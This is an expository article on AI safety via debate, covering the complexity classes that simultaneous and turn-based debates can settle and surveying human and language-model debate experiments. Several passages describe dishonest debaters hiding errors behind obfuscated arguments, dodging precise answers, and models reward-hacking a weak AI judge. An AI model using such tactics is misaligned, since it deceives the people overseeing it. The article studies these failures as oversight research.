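AI debate uses competing provers for questions that are too hard for a person to answer or check alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems. Two systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks. The proposal relies on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. According to the paper, only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

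Researchers have studied an idealised version of AI debate to see what debate could settle in theory. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that makes no mistakes, and the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. If each debater submits one argument without seeing the other's, the idealised debate is an S2P game.

### The debate game

In a debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and names one winner. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

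Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover the beaches, the weather and every other destination, but the debate follows one line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can settle.

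If the judge can rank any two destinations, two turns are enough to find the best one, because Bob, who goes second, can beat any other choice by naming a better place. One simultaneous exchange, in which each debater submits a destination and the judge keeps the better one, also works because nothing beats the best destination. Both formats need a consistent ranking, and they fail if the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Corsica to Bali, and Alaska to Corsica. If the debaters take turns, Bob always wins by naming whichever destination beats the first. In a simultaneous exchange, every submission loses to one of the other destinations, as in rock, paper, scissors.

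### Turns and complexity classes

Irving and colleagues showed how the questions a judge can answer depend on the number of statements the judge hears. With no statements, the judge can answer only questions in P. One statement extends this to NP, because a single debater can supply a certificate. With two, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply from Bob, which is the form of a Sigma2P question. Each further statement adds a quantifier and so moves the class up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE.

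| format | condition for a yes-answer | class |
|---|---|---|
| no debaters | the judge's own test passes | P |
| yes-prover alone | some y passes the test | NP |
| yes-prover first, then no-prover | some y beats every reply z | Sigma2P |
| no-prover first, then yes-prover | every z loses to some reply y | Pi2P |
| both at once | some y beats every z (for a no-answer, some z beats every y) | S2P |
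| polynomially many turns | the yes-prover can force a win | PSPACE |

The S2P row is an inference from the definitions. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous moves as a variant but don't assign it a class. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post that sorts AI safety proposals by the classes they reach, has no entry for a single simultaneous exchange. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, formally defines debate as a series of rounds. In each round, both provers send a message that may depend on the question and on messages from earlier rounds. If there is only one round, each prover writes from the question alone. If we also require that the prover who is right has a message that beats every opposing message, we get the definition of S2P.

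The main reason to let debaters speak at the same time is fairness. In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, the debaters took turns revealing pixels of an image to the judge, and the second player had an advantage because it could copy any winning strategy of the first. Simultaneous moves make the game symmetric, but Irving and colleagues warn that they may also make it noisier or harder to learn. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses simultaneous statements because earlier evidence suggested that judges can favour the second speaker.

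When debaters take turns, one of them can always force a win, whatever the question and the judge, so the debate always has a definite result under optimal play. A simultaneous debate treats both debaters the same, but it has a definite result only if one of them has an argument that wins against every argument the other could make.

As far as anyone knows, a debate can settle more problems if one debater can reply to the other. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) defines a format in which a proposer chooses an answer and argues for it, and a responder then tries to refute it. With one argument and one reply, this format can settle exactly the problems in Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P, which contains S2P.

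A second simultaneous round is also enough to decide every problem in Sigma2P and Pi2P. If the yes-prover speaks only in the first round and the no-prover only in the second, the debate is a Sigma2P game, and swapping the roles gives Pi2P. Debates with any fixed number of simultaneous rounds still decide only problems in the polynomial hierarchy, because the existence of a winning strategy over k rounds can be written as "there is a first message such that for every opposing message there is a second message ...", with 2k quantifiers.

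### Why one exchange probably cannot reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show what long debates add. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. The rules make her split the total into a count for 0–7 and a count for 8–15, and she says four and three. Bob points to 8–15, which contains only two primes, 11 and 13. Alice now says there are two primes in 8–11 and one in 12–15, and Bob points to 8–11. She says there is one in 8–9 and one in 10–11, and Bob points to 8–9. Alice then has to claim that 8 or 9 is prime, and the judge can check that neither is.

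For numbers below 2^100, the same debate takes 100 splits. Alice can't put all her answers into one message, because she would need a count for every range Bob might question, and there are more than 10^30 of them. In a simultaneous exchange, Bob also can't point to an error in a message he hasn't read.

Cai's theorem shows that S2P lies in ZPP^NP, which in turn lies in PSPACE. If one simultaneous exchange could settle every PSPACE question, PSPACE would therefore equal ZPP^NP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to S2P. A randomised computer with an NP oracle could then play any polynomially long board game perfectly in expected polynomial time. Most theorists expect this to be false, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE, so it remains possible that a cleverer judge could settle every PSPACE question in one exchange.

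Toda's theorem implies that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to S2P if one simultaneous exchange could settle every question about the exact number of satisfying assignments of a formula.

A judge can also decide a long debate by reading only a few bits of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that debates in which the judge reads O(log n) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with an advice string for each input length. The main tool is *cross-examination*. Alice writes out the value of every gate in a circuit, and Bob either accepts or names one gate whose value is wrong. If the circuit has 1,024 gates, the judge reads ten bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check its output against its two inputs. Bob has to see Alice's values before he can name a gate, so this method does not carry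 over directly to a simultaneous exchange.

### Three claims about a program

Suppose a company uses a program to schedule jobs on a machine. Two AI debaters argue about the program in one simultaneous exchange, and a polynomial-time algorithm judges the debate.

Suppose the claim is "The program has a bug." The yes-prover submits an input on which the program fails, and the judge runs the program on it. For example, a program might average two numbers by adding them and halving the sum, storing every number in eight bits, which can represent only −128 to 127. The yes-prover submits 100 and 120. Their sum, 220, wraps around to −36, so the program outputs −18 instead of 110. If there is no bug, the program works on every input, so the no-prover wins without submitting anything.

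Whether a program fails on some input is an NP question as long as the program runs in polynomial time and the judge can recognise a wrong output. If the yes-prover shows no failing input, the judge learns something only because an ideal yes-prover would have found one if it existed. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, and a real debater may miss the few that fail.

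To refute the claim *"This is the cheapest valid schedule,"* the no-prover submits a cheaper valid schedule, and the judge checks that it is valid and compares the costs. Suppose there are three jobs, and A must run before C. The valid orders are A-B-C at a cost of 9, A-C-B at 4 and B-A-C at 5. If the program has printed B-A-C, the no-prover can refute the claim by submitting A-C-B. It can't win with C-B-A, which costs only 3 but runs C before A. If the program has printed A-C-B, no submission refutes the claim.

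Here only the no-prover has to submit anything, so the claim is a coNP question. Other questions about the cheapest schedule, such as whether it ends with job B, need submissions from both provers. The judge can settle this one the same way as the question about the largest satisfying assignment, by keeping the cheaper of two valid schedules and checking its last job. The cheapest schedule is A-C-B, so the yes-prover wins by submitting it.

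Suppose two provers debate the claim that every attack on a program has a defence. The program listens on 1,000 network ports, an attack hits one port, and a defence closes one port. The claim is true, because closing the port under attack always works. If the no-prover has to name an attack first, the yes-prover wins by replying with the same port.

In a simultaneous exchange, the yes-prover must choose a port before it sees the attack. Closing port 7 loses to an attack on port 8, which would itself lose if the yes-prover closed port 8. The game matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, with ones only on the diagonal, so neither prover has an irrefutable certificate. If both choose at random, the yes-prover wins once in 1,000 debates even though it is right.

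The yes-prover can do better if the judge accepts a program as a defence. The yes-prover submits the rule "close the port that the attack hits", and the judge runs this rule on the no-prover's attack. The rule works for all 1,000 attacks, so its row is all ones. If the claim were false because nothing could close port 13, the no-prover would submit an attack on port 13 and no rule could stop it. Allowing programs therefore lets the exchange settle the claim whether it is true or false.

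Sengupta's proof uses this idea by having the yes-prover submit a circuit that finds satisfying assignments. If SAT has small circuits, every true claim of this form has a short program that computes the defences. Without that assumption, every attack may have a defence although no short program can find them all. For example, suppose an attack is a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes, and the defence is its two factors. Every such number has factors, but nobody knows a short, fast program that finds them on an ordinary computer. The yes-prover may therefore have no irrefutable certificate. The no-prover doesn't have one either, because for any single attack there is a program that contains the right factors.

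### Coins, random play, human advice and repeated debates

Russell and Sundaram proved that a judge who tosses coins after reading the two arguments can settle no more questions than one who does not, provided the debater who is right can win with probability at least 2/3. The class of questions that can be settled grows to PSPACE only if the judge may send each debater a private random question before they write.

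Letting the judge flip coins doesn't save it much reading in long debates either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, a randomised judge that errs at most a third of the time must read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. For an input of about a million bits, that is at least 17 bits, compared with at least 20 for a deterministic judge.

Letting debaters choose their arguments at random adds no power as long as the debater who is right wins clearly more often than the other, because approximating the value of a game is complete for promise-S2P. In the game with 1,000 ports, the yes-prover has only a 0.1% chance of winning if the claim is true and no chance if it is false. A judge could tell these cases apart by holding thousands of debates. With 2^100 possible attacks, though, the judge would need about 10^30 debates to see one win. In general, telling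 a value of zero from a tiny positive value is Pi2P-hard.

A judge may also need human opinions that no algorithm can compute. Theorists usually model the human as an oracle that answers short questions from the judge and both debaters. Cai's theorem still holds if all machines receive the same oracle, so one simultaneous exchange stays within ZPP^NP relative to the human. Long debates still reach PSPACE relative to the human, because the proof only has two players take turns choosing strings. Relative to an oracle that Buhrman and Fortnow built, one simultaneous exchange is strictly weaker than Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P, and therefore weaker than a long debate, with no unproved assumption. That artificial oracle doesn't describe anyone's judgement, but its existence implies that any proof that one exchange is as powerful as a long debate would have to use something about the human besides the answers.

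A judge could also hold many one-exchange debates, choosing each new question based on earlier verdicts. If one debater has an irrefutable argument for each question, this adds no power either, because P^S2P = S2P. Without that condition, the judge can still settle only problems in P^prSBP, which lies inside the polynomial hierarchy.

If the debaters reuse one argument for all questions of the same length, the format can settle only O2P problems, all of which have polynomial-size circuits. Irving and colleagues noted that letting debaters remember earlier debates doesn't change optimal play, because the game is zero-sum.

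### Finding the winning argument

A debater that knows the right answer may still lose to an opponent arguing for the wrong one, because finding an irrefutable certificate can be as hard as any total search problem whose solutions can be checked with an NP oracle. The claim about debaters is an inference from Fortnow's theorem, which doesn't mention AI debate.

Lechner and colleagues make a similar point about debates with turns, where a winning strategy may exist without being findable. They also doubt that AI systems will ever solve NP-hard problems in the worst case, because ordinary or quantum computers can presumably simulate any physical machine efficiently. They expect the advantage of AI systems to come mostly from regularities they have learned about the world, so they argue that a theory of debate should describe learning.

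In their model, the debaters face a series of questions and a single judge, and they know only a set of rules the judge might be using. After each debate they learn the verdict but never the true answer. For some sets of rules, debaters who try to beat each other can never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make only a constant number of mistakes. The S2P game involves no such learning, because the provers know the verifier from the start.

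Complexity classes also describe human judges poorly, because they describe how the required resources grow with the size of the input, while a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that he can solve any SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses, even though SAT is NP-complete, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P.

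### Debaters with limited computing power

Long debates between debaters with realistic limits face the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into many smaller claims, at least one of which must be false. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, both debaters may know that one of these is wrong while neither knows which. Bob then can't point to the error, and Alice wins.

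Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed two kinds of debate to deal with it. Doubly-efficient debate works for debaters with limited computing power, but only on a restricted class of problems. Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, covers problems that break down into parts in a stable way, so that the answer doesn't depend on every part being right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same problems.

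In the protocol, Alice splits a claim into smaller ones and states which are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, which wins him the debate, or picks one of the smaller claims to argue about next. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. By picking one of the 66 at random, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie could have changed the result, and Bob would have had a one in 50 chance of catching it. The rules therefore let Bob win in that case by showing that 50 is too close to the threshold.

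If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each step and the debate goes three steps deep, he catches a lie with probability 1/64. Repeating the debate 300 times catches it about 99% of the time, even though the bottom level has 99³ = 970,299 claims. Li and colleagues also proved that the protocol is close to the best possible. If every split of a claim into smaller ones gives Bob at most a 1/ρ chance, then any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least on the order of ρ^d human answers for a debate d steps deep. They conclude that further progress requires dropping the black-box assumption.

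The new protocol differs from prover-estimator debate much as S2P differs from Sigma2P. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can beat each dishonest strategy of Alice's, but his winning strategy may depend on hers. In the new protocol, Bob's honest strategy wins with high probability whatever Alice does. A simultaneous exchange needs the stronger guarantee, because neither debater can adapt to the other.

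Debate may be unnecessary for some of these problems. *How to Avoid Debate* gives single-prover protocols, including one for computations whose result doesn't change if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. It also covers the case where the human answers follow a low-degree polynomial, but real human answers are unlikely to have that form.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a safety argument that relies on debate also needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input and guarantees that training explores enough possible strategies. In a list of open research problems, UK AISI calls every existing protocol insufficient in at least one way.

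### Judges who make mistakes

If certificates have 100 bits, an all-1 row has about 10^30 entries. If the judge gets even one of these wrong, the no-prover has a column that beats the row. An optimal no-prover will find that column, so unlimited computing power helps the debater who is wrong. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges, which corrects mistakes that differ from judge to judge but not mistakes that most people share. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies these shared mistakes as a weak point of debate.

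Wrong verdicts can also multiply the debaters' mistakes in training. Lechner and colleagues proved that for every constant d above 1 there are learning problems where the debaters make at most d mistakes if all verdicts are right, but at least on the order of d·k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10 and 1,000 wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 10,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answer after each question, a comparable problem would lead to little more than 1,000. Their debaters take turns, so the result applies to simultaneous exchanges only by analogy.

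Human judges can also be persuaded by things other than an argument's merits. Irving and colleagues name *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. In *Writeup*, a 2020 progress report on debate experiments, Barnes and Paul Christiano describe free-form debates in which the dishonest debater avoided precise answers and steered the discussion away from its weak points. In a single simultaneous exchange, the opponent can't ask for a precise answer. The honest debater has to predict the evasion and answer it in advance, and the judge has to notice without help what the other argument leaves out.

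## Experiments on single-exchange and simultaneous debates

Experimenters have people or language models act as judge and debaters, and they count how often the judge picks the right answer. In most experiments, each question has one right and one wrong answer, and the experimenters assign one to each debater. They then compare the judge's accuracy with that of a judge who gets less help or a different kind of help.

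### Speaking order and number of rounds

In a simultaneous round, neither debater sees the other's statement while writing. In a sequential round, Bob reads Alice's statement before he writes his own. Speaking order and the number of rounds together determine what the debaters can reply to:

| format | what Alice has read | what Bob has read | statements that get no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| one simultaneous round | the question | the question | both |
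| one sequential round | the question | Alice's statement | Bob's |
| three simultaneous rounds | all earlier rounds | all earlier rounds | the last two |
| three sequential rounds | all earlier rounds | all earlier rounds and Alice's latest statement | Bob's last |

When the rules assign debaters opposite answers, neither has a reason to copy the other, so simultaneity removes only the ability to react to the other's statement. Over three simultaneous rounds, debaters can still react to everything except the last pair of statements. Only a single simultaneous round, the format that corresponds to S2P, rules out replies altogether. A three-round experiment therefore cannot show how much worse a single exchange is when it is simultaneous.

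The order in which the judge reads the statements can also affect the verdict, and one statement comes first on the page even if the debaters write at the same time. Experimenters can check for this effect by swapping the two statements and asking for another verdict. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that this doesn't work for sequential debates, because swapping the statements would make the exchange incoherent.

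### Human writers and a single exchange

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) tested one simultaneous round with human debaters and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, adding one to three short quotes from the text. The writers worked independently and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

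The judges were 194 crowdworkers, and three of them judged each question in each of three conditions. They always had 90 seconds to search the full story. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also saw the writers' quotes, and in the third they saw the quotes and the arguments. The paper reports accuracy separately for three groups of questions:

- with the story alone, 62.5% to 70.2%;
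- with the quotes added, 72.3% to 74.0%;
- with the quotes and the arguments, 67.7% to 71.7%.

The quotes helped judges in every group, probably because they showed where to look. Accuracy was 1.6 to 4.6 points lower with the arguments than with the quotes alone, but Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. In a survey of 91 judges, nearly a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. Judges chose an answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words arguing for it.

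One possible explanation was that the opposing arguments did not address each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired writers to produce counterarguments to the existing arguments, effectively adding a second simultaneous round. They started with 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Each judge gave one verdict after the arguments and another after the counterarguments, with up to five minutes for each.

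Judges who saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time after one round and 72.2% after two. Judges who saw only quotes were right 74.8% of the time both times. The remaining verdicts were wrong or abstentions. When the experimenters changed the bonuses to encourage abstaining, accuracy with arguments rose from 60.6% at the first verdict to 64.7% at the second, but accuracy without them also rose, from 63.3% to 66.7%. With abstentions left out, neither the arguments, the second round nor the bonuses had a statistically significant effect.

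Raters found that 90% of the counterarguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the opposing argument, and gave them average quality scores of 7.9 and 7.1 out of 10, respectively. With only 16 judges, though, the study could have missed a small benefit.

### Judges who cannot read the story

Later experimenters hid the story from the judge, so the debaters knew much more. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge saw only the debaters' statements and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 debaters and judges came mostly from New York University's debate team. The opening statements were simultaneous and later turns were sequential. The judge could comment and ask questions, and decided when to end the debate.

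The baseline was *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Michael and colleagues also ran both formats with human judges and GPT-4 as the debater or consultant.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated for three simultaneous rounds, with at most 150 words per statement. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each statement, and a model picked the most persuasive. In the human test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. One baseline was a judge who saw only the question and the two answers.

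| judge | debaters | debate | consultancy | question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people (Michael and colleagues) | people | 84% | 74% | – |
| people (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | – |
| people (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| language model (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was significant at p = 0.04, with 154 debates and 96 consultancies. If we treat the debates as independent, the 84% for debate has a margin of error of about six points either way. With GPT-4 as the debater, the difference was not significant. Khan and colleagues reported p = 0.001 for the ten-point gain that human judges made with debate over consultancy.

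Consultancy is hard for the judge and a weak baseline for debate, because the only expert is wrong half the time. These experiments show that two opposed experts help more than one unreliable expert when the judge cannot read the source, but they do not test whether the debaters need to reply to each other.

### One round or several

In the human debates, judges received a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who was 80% sure of the right answer would need to become about 83% sure to offset one penalty. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the wrong verdicts, about six of 24, the judge had stopped after one round, before the debaters could refute each other. They recommend requiring at least one more round. But this share of errors doesn't show that stopping early was less accurate, because accuracy also depends on how many one-round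 debates ended with the right verdict.

Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six with language models as judges. Accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, while weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds so that debaters could criticise each other in the second and defend themselves in the third.

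They did not run this comparison with human judges, but they asked 16 judges about it. None said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. These are the judges' impressions, and extra rounds might not have made their verdicts more accurate.

The task may explain why one round was often enough. The judge mainly needs to know what a short story says, and one or two quotes can settle that. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that debaters may gain nothing from exposing flaws in each other's arguments on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, since the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

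Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters had a source text that the judges could not see. Five had no source text and covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and one used images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four language models ranging from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Reducing the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on the judges' accuracy.

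The experiment could miss a difference of several points on a single task, because an accuracy of 75% on 128 questions has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. Pooling the five tasks that have no source text reduces the margin to about 3.4 points.

The judge may also be unable to use the replies, in which case more rounds are of little use. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument.

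Debaters in these studies received only instructions, or at most a choice among sampled arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) studies models trained to debate by competing against copies of themselves. Judges were equally accurate with a model trained for single-turn debates and one trained for two-turn debates.

Their *double consultancy* baseline helps isolate the value of replies, because the judge reads a case for each answer from consultants who do not respond to each other. On questions the model itself could answer, accuracy was 73.5% with a single consultant, 82.2% with double consultancy and 82.5% with debate. On harder questions, it was 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. So most of debate's benefit over a single consultant came from hearing both sides, with a possible further gain from replies on hard questions.

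### Simultaneous or sequential turns

Kenton and colleagues also compared simultaneous with sequential turns and found no significant difference in accuracy. The default debates had three rounds, so in a sequential debate Alice could answer everything Bob wrote except his last statement.

Speaking order can affect the judge even when accuracy is the same in sequential and simultaneous debates. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time in simultaneous debates. In sequential debates, the same judge might be right 85% of the time when the debater with the right answer speaks second and 65% of the time when that debater speaks first. If the two cases are equally common, the average is still 75%. To detect such a bias, experimenters need to count how often each position wins.

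In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, language models debated 145 scenarios in both sequential and simultaneous formats, with three turns each. The sequential debates favoured the second speaker. If the verdicts were used for training, a debater would be rewarded partly for its place in the speaking order. Even with simultaneous turns, judges can favour one position on the page. Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often did, and more so in debates than when they answered questions directly.

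None of these comparisons isolates the effect of being unable to reply in a single exchange. Kenton and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the speaking order separately. To isolate this effect, experimenters would need to compare one simultaneous round with one sequential round, using the same debaters, questions and word limits. They would also have to record accuracy separately for each speaker, because in the sequential round Bob can rebut Alice but Alice cannot rebut Bob.

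### Average accuracy and optimal debaters

A judge's average accuracy measures how well a format works for a particular judge, set of questions and set of opponents, but not whether an argument is irrefutable. Suppose the correct debater's argument beats 97 of 100 possible replies. If the opponent picks a reply at random, the judge will be right 97% of the time, but an optimal opponent will always pick one of the other three and win.

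The experiments also can't place a problem inside or outside S2P, because the questions in these datasets have a fixed size. The answers are also already known, and Khan and colleagues tested only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. A person who could read the whole story would therefore not need a debate.

Kenton and colleagues compared debaters using a single simultaneous exchange. They paired the opening statements of five models or model settings and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 512 of these pairings. They then calculated separate Elo ratings, which estimate a player's strength from wins and losses, for defending right and wrong answers. Every debater had a higher rating when it defended the right answer. So honest arguments had an advantage on average even without replies, although the judge was as capable as the best debater.

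Debater strength matters because an optimal debater would be stronger than any in these tests. Khan and colleagues compared 20 model debaters and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of this relation between debater strength and accuracy across more tasks, and choosing the best of four statements did not clearly raise accuracy.

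The debaters on both sides were far from optimal. Khan and colleagues reviewed wrong verdicts by human judges in debates and found that the debater with the right answer had used the available quotes poorly in 67% of cases. Michael and colleagues found a similar problem in 46% of their wrong debate verdicts. Better honest debaters should prevent some of these errors, but dishonest debaters would improve too. Michael and colleagues warn that their debaters may have missed effective dishonest strategies. Training that rewards honesty may also have made the language models worse at defending wrong answers.

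### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old, so we cannot tell from the 2024 results how current models would debate. Newer experiments have mostly changed the judge, the task or the training.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges who already either agreed with the scientific consensus on COVID-19 or were sceptical of it. It compared 448 debate sessions with 448 consultancy sessions, and both groups of judges were more accurate with debate. Among judges who agreed with the consensus, 8.6% went from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after a consultancy. The QuALITY experiments had not tested the effect of prior opinions, because their judges had none about the fictional stories.

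In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models either debate or work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. With the weakest judge, the collaborative format was 6.3% better than debate on average, but with two stronger judges it was 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The experimenters suggest that strong judges can learn from the conflict, while weak judges find it easier to check an agreed answer.

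Two other experiments used debate for different purposes and reached opposite conclusions about extra rounds. In *MADRAG* (2026), a model judge scored essays after reading an advocate's argument and a sceptic's rebuttal. Adding a second round made the judge's scores agree much less with the reference scores, and putting the sceptic first also gave poor results. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed difficult science questions in sequence, and the majority answer was taken as final. In a pilot with 50 questions, most of the gain in accuracy came between the first and fourth rounds. Unlike debaters with assigned sides, these models could change their answers after reading each other's.

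*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that replies can help. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts provide the reward, so a model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The experimenters trained models with one turn, in which Alice spoke alone, two turns, in which Bob replied to her, or three turns, in which Alice also replied to Bob.

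With a deliberately weakened judge, each additional turn, up to three, improved both accuracy and how well the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth during training. With three turns, the weakened judge came close to the accuracy the standard judge reached with two. All turns were sequential, so the experiment measures the value of replies but does not test simultaneous statements.

The result seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that weaker judges became less accurate as the rounds continued. Their debaters had no training in debate, and their task depended on finding quotes. In the 2026 experiment, training could teach Bob to find errors that the judge would miss alone, and could teach Alice to exploit the judge if nobody answered her. Extra turns might therefore matter more in training than in a test with fixed models.

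In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported on 200 simultaneous debates in which one model defended a true statement and another defended a false one. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and both people and language models judged the debates. The human judges corrected their judgments, but the weaker models did not. If this holds for other tasks, experiments that use weak models in place of human judges may underestimate how much people gain from debate. Because the debaters could reply to each other in the second and third rounds, a single simultaneous exchange might help human judges less.
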